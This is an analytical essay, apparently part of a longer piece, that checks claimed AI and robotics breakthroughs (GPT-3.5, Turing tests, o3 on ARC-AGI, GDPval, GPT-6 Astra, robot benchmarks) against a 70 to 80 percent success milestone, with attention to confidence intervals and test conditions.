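- Compare the lower end of the interval with the threshold, not just the measured rate.
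- Treat "better than the leading competitor" as a ranking, which is compatible with any success rate.
- Treat a video as one success out of an unknown number of attempts.

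## Breakthroughs declared for language models

Wang He equates a 70 to 80 percent success rate on unseen tasks with the conversational ability of early chat models. If the comparison holds, ChatGPT should have completed roughly that share of the requests it received in its first weeks. Nobody seems to have measured the share at the time, but several tests measured something close enough to check the comparison.

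### What GPT-3.5 scored

ChatGPT first ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The best-known score for that series comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-3.5 at 70.0 percent, the bottom of Wang He's range. But each question has four possible answers, so random guessing earns 25 percent. If GPT-3.5 guessed at random on every question it couldn't otherwise answer, it answered about 60 percent correctly without guessing ((70 − 25) / 75). The prompt also included five worked examples before each question, so the test wasn't zero-shot.

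Other models had already reached this level. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), beating an expert forecast of 63.4 percent for June 2023. In October 2022 Google reported 70.7 percent for U-PaLM and 75.2 percent for Flan-PaLM. The public couldn't use any of these models, and people don't generally call Flan-PaLM a breakthrough.

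The table compares GPT-3.5 with the best rival that had no extra training for the test. All the rivals are Google models announced before ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0% | 70.7% (U-PaLM) |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 85.2% (PaLM) |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 85.1% (PaLM) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 57.1% | 58.8% (Minerva) |
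| HumanEval (short programs) | 48.1% | 26.2% (PaLM) |

GPT-3.5 was well ahead only in programming. The average of its five scores depends on which tests are in the table. With HumanEval included, the average is 68 percent, which is close to Wang He's range. Replacing HumanEval with problems from the programming site LeetCode lowers it to 61 percent. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of 41 easy LeetCode problems, 8 of 80 medium ones and none of 45 hard ones, or 12 percent overall.

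### How it handled requests

Exam questions are a poor sample of what people ask a chatbot. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, which OpenAI later called a sibling of ChatGPT, on real prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They had built the model by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples and ratings from about 40 contractors.

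Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. These percentages don't measure how many requests either model completed, because a contractor can prefer one of two bad answers. The same applies to GPT-4, whose answers people preferred to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of 5,214 prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues measured one kind of failure directly. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as a summary, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. In their data, 45.6 percent of requests were for generating text, 12.4 percent for answering open questions and 11.2 percent for brainstorming. People therefore used the model largely for work with a low break-even success rate.

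After ChatGPT's release, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it zero-shot on 20 standard language datasets in seven task categories, in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* ChatGPT did well on many tasks that require reasoning, such as arithmetic, but struggled with sequence tagging, which means labelling individual words, for example as names or places.

*ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks and found that it did worse than the best specialised system on every one. The average gap was 17.2 percentage points, or 10.3 without the eight tasks about recognising emotions. The result is more favourable to Wang He's analogy than it sounds, because each specialised system could do only the one task it was trained for, while ChatGPT came fairly close to most of them with no such training.

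Even these scores may overstate ChatGPT's ability. *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (2024) warns that ChatGPT was very likely trained on the benchmark data, and reports that it generalised less well to newly collected data.

The closest measure to a completion rate on real requests comes from programming. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), researchers gave ChatGPT 517 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and checked the answers by hand. More than half were wrong. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025) puts the share of wrong or partly wrong answers at 52 percent, which leaves 48 percent correct (95 percent interval, 44 to 52), far below 70 percent. The questions were probably harder than average, since people tend to post on a forum when they are stuck.

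In the same study, participants rated human answers higher overall but sometimes preferred a wrong answer from ChatGPT because it was articulate. A count of satisfied users would therefore have overstated how many requests ChatGPT completed. A robot company would find it harder to benefit from this mistake, because people can see whether a robot has brought the water.

### What changed in November 2022

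GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020, and InstructGPT became their default model in January 2022. According to OpenAI, the model behind ChatGPT came from a series that finished training in early 2022. On 30 November, OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free website where anyone could type a request and then ask a follow-up question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a million people had signed up within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

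Language models crossed no measured threshold that month. Models with similar test scores had existed for most of the year, and November mainly changed access and adoption. Ability still mattered, since GPT-3 had been on sale for two years without anything like this response. The contractors' strong preference for InstructGPT suggests one reason, which is that GPT-3 often needed examples before it did what people wanted. Language models may well have crossed some threshold of usefulness between 2020 and early 2022, but nobody can say whether it was completing 40 percent of requests or 75 percent. ChatGPT's record doesn't support Wang He's number, though it may still be a sensible target for robots.

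### The Turing test

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast and did not say that fooling people 30 percent of the time would show that a machine could think. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he imagined a jury instead and asked only that the machine fool "a considerable proportion" of it. He thought that success with no questions barred was at least 100 years away.

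Contest organisers later turned the forecast into a pass mark. On 7 June 2014, at a University of Reading event at the Royal Society in London, 33 percent of the judges took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human. Because the share was above 30 percent, the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. Eugene had reached 29 percent at a similar event in 2012.

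Eugene fooled 10 of 30 judges, or 33 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 51 percent. A program with a true rate of exactly 30 percent would fool at least 10 of 30 judges about 41 percent of the time. To show a rate above 30 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, Eugene would have had to fool at least 14.

Most critics objected to the program's character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy named Eugene. Judges could attribute its odd English and gaps in knowledge to his age and nationality. Kevin Warwick, the University of Reading professor who organized the event, replied that judges could ask about any topic, unlike in earlier contests. He was right about the topics, but a judge who expects little from a child will accept evasive answers on any of them. The announcement led to no useful product and changed little in research.

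Language models did far better a decade later. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran a series of tests with five-minute conversations and included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, for comparison. In their first two studies, each interrogator talked to either a person or a machine. In the third, each interrogator talked to both at once, as in Turing's game.

| Study | ELIZA judged human | Best model judged human | People judged human |
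|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* | 22% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 27% when paired with GPT-4.5 |

GPT-4 passed in 2023 by the 30 percent rule. If passing requires judges to take the machine for human at least as often as they do a real person, GPT-4 failed twice and GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. The choice of pass mark therefore changes the date of the breakthrough by about two years.

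The result also depended on the instructions. GPT-4.5 reached 73 percent when prompted to play a humanlike character. Without that character it scored 36 percent, and GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT, scored 21 percent. As with π0.7 and the air fryer, a carefully written prompt raised the score by roughly a factor of two or more without any change to the weights.

The test measures something narrow. In the 2023 study, interrogators gave linguistic style as their reason in 35 percent of cases and social or emotional traits in 27 percent, which suggests they were mostly not probing for intelligence. Jones and Bergen accept this limit and defend the test as a measure of how well machines can pass for people, which matters for fraud and manipulation. Passing it had little to do with commercial value. Two weeks after the 2025 paper appeared, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5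 from its API in favour of a cheaper model.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The claim for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 was based on a much better test, ARC-AGI-1. In each of its puzzles, the solver infers a different rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The threshold was 85 percent, which ARC Prize had set for its competition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two scores for o3 on 100 hidden puzzles.

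| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Only the second score is above 85 percent, and it took about 172 times as much computing power as the first. With 100 puzzles, the 95 percent confidence interval for that score runs from about 80 to 93 percent, so o3's true rate may have been below 85 percent. The dollar figures are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised as OpenAI priced similar models. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve each puzzle.

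GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier that year, so o3's improvement was far larger than any statistical uncertainty. Chollet called the improvement a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

A more technical objection is that OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, about 300 of 400. ARC Prize publishes these puzzles for this purpose, and the hidden ones follow different rules, so the model wasn't trained on the test tasks. But it had practised the format, and at the time ARC Prize had not tested a version without that practice, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much it had helped. ARC Prize also noted that a combination of many small competition programs reached 81 percent on another hidden set. Those programs could only solve such puzzles, so a high score alone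 doesn't prove general ability.

OpenAI never released the version of o3 that set the record in December 2024, and it confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. ARC Prize tested the released model, which scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored less than 3 percent at both settings. Anyone who had relied on the December result to rule that an available system had met a milestone would have overstated the released model's score by more than 30 points.

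Chollet correctly predicted that costs would fall quickly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI said it cost about 390 times less than the o3 preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That is roughly $12 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Thinking also reached 52.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The o3 preview was therefore a good early sign of what models would soon do, although it did not reflect what people could buy at the time.

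### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval, the company's benchmark of office work. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". GPT-5, released four months earlier, had scored 38.8 percent.

OpenAI gave no threshold for "expert level". Judges compare a professional's work with the model's and pick the better one or call it a tie. The score counts ties as well as wins, so matching the professionals could mean scoring above 50 percent, the obvious threshold. If judges called 20 percent of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60 percent. A score of 70.9 percent therefore probably indicates an advantage on these tasks, though a smaller one than its distance from 50 percent suggests.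 If the score came from one comparison on each of the 220 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues made public, its confidence interval would be 65 to 76 percent.

This number also falls in Wang He's range by coincidence. It comes from comparing the model's work with someone else's, which doesn't show whether the model completed the task. A client can reject the better of two reports, and the model may lose a comparison even when its own work was usable.

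The same generation of models had very different results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects. In the first test by Mazeika and colleagues, in 2025, GPT-5 did acceptable work on four projects, or 1.7 percent, although it matched or beat professionals in 39 percent of comparisons on another benchmark.

The kind of work explains more of this gap than the strictness of the standard or the value of the projects. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations with clear instructions, while the freelance projects include architecture, animation and game development, where one unusable file can make the whole job unacceptable. Both tests compare the result with a professional's, and the typical freelance project was not worth much more than the typical GDPval task.

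OpenAI described GDPval as a test of "well-specified knowledge work", and GPT-5.2's score is good evidence about such work, but it doesn't support a claim about jobs in general. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to making such a claim in spring 2026, when he said that new models had gone from doing "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". The remark, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, has the same form as the robot founders' milestone and leaves out the same things. A lawyer who mostly drafts contracts and an animator could both think it describes their work, but it would be true for at most one of them.

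### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

In the same interview, Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He was estimating how close the goal was, not the share of tasks a system could complete. When he launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

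Three days later, in September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived, without qualifying the claim or defining the term. Nvidia had supplied the chips used to train Astra. Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that the company needn't stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). That definition could at least be checked, although Huang named no company that had met it.

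OpenAI's charter sets a written threshold for AGI, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra's results with this definition. "Most" means more than 50 percent, and "outperform" sets the standard of performance, but the definition doesn't specify which tasks count. If physical labour counts and makes up, say, 40 percent of economically valuable work, a model that works only on computers would have to outperform people at more than five sixths of the remaining work to pass half of the total. If physical labour doesn't count, the model would only have to outperform people at more than half of the computer work.

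The strongest evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, on which Astra scored 99.9 percent with one harness and 62.7 percent with another. It also learned quickly. About 500 members of the public played the games for ARC Prize, which set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This baseline is demanding because it excludes people who gave up. With the more helpful harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people, and acknowledged that this result went against its hypothesis.

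ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence was still lacking, according to The Next Web (2026).

Astra scored lower on tests that resemble paid work. It reached 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry a business process through several steps. These scores don't show whether a person would have done better, so they can't settle the question under the charter either. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is progress towards the "highly autonomous" part of the definition.

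Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, found less improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored no higher than Sol on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra also ranked lower on the firm's version of GDPval than Sol had. The lower rank may partly reflect better competitors, but it would be surprising if Astra had suddenly reached general ability in office work.

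Critics also questioned how OpenAI had reported its results. A draft sent to journalists before the launch listed a score of 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page listed 99.9. After publication, OpenAI also changed Astra's reported rate of made-up answers from 4.2 to 2.0 percent, then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that this might be "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test under different conditions to get the best score. OpenAI's page did state that each score was the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's figures, Astra scored 98.6 percent at the maximum setting and 99.9 percent two settings lower, which probably explains the first change. The practice deserves criticism, but choosing the higher score added only 1.3 points, which has little bearing on whether Astra can play the games.

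Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, said that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters" and that Astra met only one or two of his ten criteria, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had helped write an earlier definition that compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability, each worth 10 percent. GPT-5 had scored about 57 percent on it. In September he instead used ten criteria from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence.

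Forrester has a point, because a critic who changes the criteria after seeing the results makes the same mistake as a company that does. But Marcus was still right about Huang, whose claim had no criteria. The obvious next step would have been to score Astra on the earlier definition, whose weights were fixed before the model existed.

Roytburg (2026) reported within the week, in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that investors had paid little attention to the announcement. Brockman had meanwhile loosened his claim further. When he shared Huang's post, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". By the end of the month, OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

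## Breakthroughs declared for robots

No public test has shown a robot completing 70 to 80 percent of everyday tasks that nobody trained it for. Several published results reach that range, and a few pass it. But in each case, either the testers measured something easier than the milestone, such as rehearsed chores in a new home or partly finished jobs in a simulator, or the developer picked the tasks.

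### Rehearsed chores in new homes

In 2024, robots were already succeeding 90 percent of the time in unfamiliar homes, but only on five chores. For *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained a separate policy for each: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, picking up napkins, picking up paper bags and setting fallen objects upright. They then tested the robot in homes that had supplied no training data, with objects it had never handled.

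The policies alone succeeded 74.4 percent of the time. The team reached 90 percent by having a separate model check the result and send the robot back to try again if the job wasn't done. These retries count as part of the same attempt, as long as no person resets the scene between them.

If those five jobs were the whole task population, a robot would have met Wang Xingxing's 80 percent threshold more than a year before he proposed it. It would still have failed Wang He's condition, because engineers had trained each policy for the job it did.

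Physical Intelligence replaced the separate policies with a single one, π0.5, in April 2025. Robots running it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, which included about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. When the company varied the number of training homes, the version trained on the most homes performed nearly as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. This suggests that enough variety can largely make up for having no data from the test room. The result doesn't cover new chores, because robots had already put dishes in sinks and clothes in baskets during training. The company also gave credit for each step of a chore, so its averages can't be compared directly with a threshold for completed tasks.

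π0.7, released a year later, comes closer to Wang He's condition, with 60 to 80 percent on unseen tasks or unfamiliar robots. Physical Intelligence says that the same model can also use an espresso machine, take out a rubbish bag and peel vegetables without further training for each job. But the company chose the tasks, ran the tests and judged the results.

Spirit AI, a Chinese robot company, reported a 90 percent success rate in September 2026 for simple tasks in structured living rooms. A structured room lacks the clutter that makes other homes difficult for robots, and "simple" could exclude most of what an owner would ask for. In an independent test two months earlier, the model Spirit v1.5 succeeded in one of 180 attempts. The two results come from very different tasks and perhaps from different models, so the lower one doesn't refute the higher one.

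### Rehearsed tasks with outside judges

Chen and colleagues ran that independent test as the real-world part of RoboDojo. It has 18 tasks, such as stacking bowls, inserting a charger and packing a backpack. Three two-armed robots are each used for six of the tasks. The team trained ten policies on 100 demonstrations of each task and then gave each policy ten attempts per task from prearranged starting positions. Three evaluators scored every recording without knowing which policy they were watching.

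The best policy, π0.5, completed 23 of its 180 attempts, or 12.8 percent (95 percent interval, 9 to 18). The worst completed none. InternVLA-A1 had the best result on any single task, stacking bowls successfully in 7 out of 10 attempts. Coverage at 80 percent reliability was therefore zero for all ten policies, although all had been trained on every task.

Expert operators controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time. They each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the demonstrations, so an ordinary person would probably do worse. Still, their success means the policies' failures came from the software, not from weak arms or clumsy grippers.

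These scores probably understate what the best robots could do in 2026. π0.5 was already a year old, and companies that keep their models private don't appear in the ranking. Understanding Robots points out that outsiders have tested almost none of the leading American models. The public knows about the newest ones from Generalist AI, Dyna and Skild only through the companies' own videos and posts.

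When Chen and colleagues made the scenes in RoboDojo's simulated tasks unfamiliar by changing the lighting, clutter, background and objects, the top-ranked policy's average score, which includes partial credit, fell from 22.0 to 1.6 out of 100. The runner-up, which has extra training in judging three-dimensional space, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. A policy that does tolerably in the room where engineers recorded its demonstrations may therefore be almost useless in another room.

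The BEHAVIOR challenge covers longer household activities, also in simulation. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* reports that the winning team in November 2025 completed 12.4 percent of the held-out test in full and scored 26 percent with partial credit. The organisers tested every system on both public and held-out cases. Nvidia's entry beat the winner on the public cases, 14.4 percent to 11.2, but fell to 11.4 percent on the held-out ones. Huawei's fell from 12.8 to 7.6 percent. These drops are small in absolute terms, but either company would have overstated its result by at least a quarter if it had published only its public score.

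### A language model on eight robots

Until September 2026, the leading entries in such tests were specialised robot policies. Then researchers began connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to robot arms. The most extensive study so far, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), used eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations or training for any robot or task, but it received written information about each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions. On some robots it also received hints about the task, such as where to grip an object.

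A person judged every attempt by its physical outcome, regardless of whether the model reported success. Most attempts had a 60-minute limit. Results varied greatly by type of task.

| Kind of task | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Finding things around a room (one robot) | 9 of 23 | 39% |
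| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Pooling these attempts gives exactly 50 percent, and weighting the four kinds equally gives 46 percent. Astra would reach 75 percent if picking and placing made up 70 percent of the task population and the other three kinds shared the rest. A company could defend such a mix, since much of tidying a home is moving things from one place to another.

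The samples are also small. Seventeen successes out of 18 give a confidence interval of 74 to 99 percent, which doesn't establish a success rate above 80 percent even for the easiest kind of task.

One episode in the study is better evidence of general ability than the percentages. Astra had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the wrist holding the stem couldn't see the vase's mouth. A one-armed robot running Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. With two arms, Astra moved the free one until its camera showed the opening, then completed the task. Robot policies seldom learn this from demonstrations, because human operators watch the scene directly and have no reason to reposition a camera.

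In simulation, the same team scored above Wang Xingxing's threshold. Astra completed 81.9 percent of attempts on RoboDojo, compared with 6.9 percent for π0.5. But the team first let the model study demonstrations of each task and write its own notes, reference movements and code, and then allowed it up to ten times the official number of steps. Under the official step limit, the success rate was about a third as high. In a separate comparison without demonstrations, it was 15.6 percent.

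This was thorough preparation for the tasks in the test, though not training in the strict sense, because Astra's weights never changed. A milestone about unseen tasks shouldn't count success on those tasks. Astra did worse on RoboDojo's open tasks, which have no demonstrations, than on any other group, even with notes from the rest of the benchmark.

The extra steps are no more realistic than the notes. With the extended limit, an average attempt took over three hours, and the simulation paused while the model was thinking. Real robots can't draw out a task like this for long. One robot's finger reached 62 °C and stalled, and another robot's torso overheated, ending both of its attempts to collect flowers. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90 percent of each run thinking.

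### Practice runs and better controls

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, produced another number in Wang He's range. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated Unitree humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit. It fully completed 61 of 100 attempts, which gives an interval of 51 to 70 percent. The interval would be wider if it allowed for the small number of tasks.

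Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before the scored attempts. Those attempts used scenes with a different layout and lighting, but the tasks were the same. Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, and Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they were told it was fragile.

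Such results depend on the robot's controls as well as the model's abilities. The non-profit tester Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes and using about $164 of computing per attempt. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes and for about $13 each. Ten attempts are too few to establish a precise success rate, but the drop in cost is too large to be luck.

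### The Stanford kitchen

Another test of Astra looks much like the founders' picture of a robot coping in a stranger's home. A Stanford laboratory had a Unitree robot with GPT-6 Astra clean up a kitchen it had never seen, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026). The original paper, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes how much happened before the cleaning began.

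The team first told the robot to explore the room. Astra chose where to go and look while the robot collected video, depth images and laser scans. Astra then used these recordings to build a digital copy of the kitchen, which served as the robot's memory of where things were. The robot received its two jobs only after this. In one, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. In the other, a person asked for forgotten medicine without saying where it was. The robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, fetched the medicine and discarded a carton.

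Astra used five ready-made skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer, and taking something out of one. When a grasp failed, the skill retried it or reported the failure so that Astra could change its plan.

The kitchen counts as an unfamiliar environment because the system had no training data from it. The tour beforehand also seems acceptable, since most owners would let a new robot look around for a while if it then worked without further help, though a tester should record how long that takes. The test was limited in the skills it required. Both jobs consisted of five movements the robot already had, so the new part was choosing and ordering them. The robot would have failed a request to wipe the counter because it lacked that skill, even if Astra had interpreted the request correctly.

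The project page presents the two jobs as videos. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* notes that both took place in one laboratory kitchen, that the robot stood still between movements while Astra was processing, and that its finger motors overheated in longer use. Parts of the footage run at 14 times normal speed. The newspaper also reports a Robocurve test whose results fit the pattern on the eight robots. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a harder task in only 2 of 20.

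### Playground's index

Single tests like these are hard to combine into a trend because each has its own tasks and rules. The start-up Playground combines many of them in its Robot Intelligence Index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) includes a figure in the same form as the milestone, a share of tasks completed. It covers five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025. In August 2026, the best policy completed 25 percent of the tasks at least 80 percent of the time. Three months later, the share was 43 percent. The previous rise, from 17 to 25 percent, had taken a year.

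This is coverage at 80 percent reliability, and 43 percent is much higher than most of the results above would suggest. It is high partly because developers have had nearly two years to work on these five benchmarks, so the tasks are not unseen. The total may also combine results from different systems. If "the best policy" means the best one for each task, no single robot needs to have reached 43 percent.

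Playground reports that the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. That money would pay a cleaner earning $20 an hour for nearly six hours.

Like RoboArena's ranking, the index rates policies against each other, so it can't show whether a robot can complete a given percentage of unseen tasks. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the leading policy of October 2024, are about 100 to 1.

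Playground thinks the recent jump comes from AI companies training their language models specifically for robot control, because the new models are far better at it than their programming scores would predict. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above that prediction, which corresponds to about nine times the odds. If this explanation is right, the models were trained on robot control in general, which Wang He's condition allows. Public scores can't show whether they also practiced on the benchmarks' own tasks, which the condition doesn't allow. Playground also invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it gains when people pay attention to its rankings and to the speed of progress. That is a smaller conflict of interest than a robot maker's, but outsiders should still recalculate the 43 percent from the underlying results before relying on it.

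### The results side by side

The table grades the main results on the conditions that matter most for the milestone.

| Result | What was new | Preparation for the task | Scoring | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Utility Models: 90% | Homes, objects | One trained policy per job | Completion, with automatic retries | Developer |
| π0.5 in new homes | Homes | Same kinds of chore in other homes | Partial credit | Developer |
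| π0.7: 60 to 80% | Tasks or robots | None deliberate | Completion | Developer |
| RoboDojo, real robots: 12.8% | Little | 100 demonstrations per task | Completion, three blind judges | Independent |
| BEHAVIOR challenge: 12.4% | Held-out cases | Demonstrations | Completion | Independent |
| Astra on eight robots: 0 to 94% | Tasks, robots | Written hints | Completion, judged by a person | Independent |
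| Astra on RoboDojo, simulated: 81.9% | Little, except in the open tasks | Notes from demonstrations, up to ten times the steps | Completion | Independent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid: 61% | Scenes | Five practice runs per task | Completion | Independent |
| Stanford kitchen | One room, order of steps | Tour of the room, five ready-made skills | Videos | Developer |

The independent tests that produced high scores allowed practice or demonstrations. Among results on tasks without such preparation, only π0.7's reach the milestone's range overall, and its developer reported them. The study of Astra on eight robots comes closest to a fair test. Its results suggest that the best system of autumn 2026 completed about half of a small and rather arbitrary set of tasks, very slowly.

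### One breakthrough or many small ones

Wang Xingxing expects a general model to enable robots to pass the threshold almost at once. TechRadar reports that he suggested in October that a GPT-7 released next year "could directly crack the problems of embodied intelligence". Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, gives a reason to expect a sudden change. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, he argues that language models can already plan complex tasks, so a robot will be able to do them as soon as it can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements. He thinks a robot could be assembling copies of itself in less than two years.

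The arithmetic of long tasks supports part of this. If a robot's success rate on each of ten independent steps rises from 90 to 98 percent, the share of jobs it finishes rises from 35 to 82 percent. Steady improvement in grasping would therefore look to the robot's owner like a sudden jump to finishing most of its work.

Progress has also surprised experts. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as using a key and peeling an orange, and expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the 15 within three and a half months. Holson told Scientific American that this was "so much faster than I was expecting".

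Understanding AI uses the same episode to argue that much work remains. Operators had repeatedly steered the robots through each job to produce training data. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, about eight hours of recordings. The trained robots were 4 to 10 times slower than a person at most of the tasks and failed nearly half the time. In January Holson issued a harder set of tasks, including making a bed and hammering a nail, and seven months later nobody seemed to have announced a solution to any of them.

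On this view, handling objects, coping with new settings, working for hours and staying safe around people are separate problems. Solving them all will take many years or even decades, and robots will meanwhile enter one job at a time. When Understanding AI's reporter visited a Chinese pharmacy warehouse in May 2026, a robot from Galbot, Wang He's company, needed about 40 seconds to take each box off a shelf. Galbot had to train it on every new item the warehouse stocked. Epoch AI, in an assessment that predates GPT-6 Astra, also found that developers had rarely demonstrated transfer to new tasks, and that most demonstrations used robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting.

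Astra has weakened that last objection because it attempts new tasks on new robots without fine-tuning, but researchers disagree about where this leads. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model may be able to both reason and control movements well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replies that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a small local model whenever its internet connection failed.

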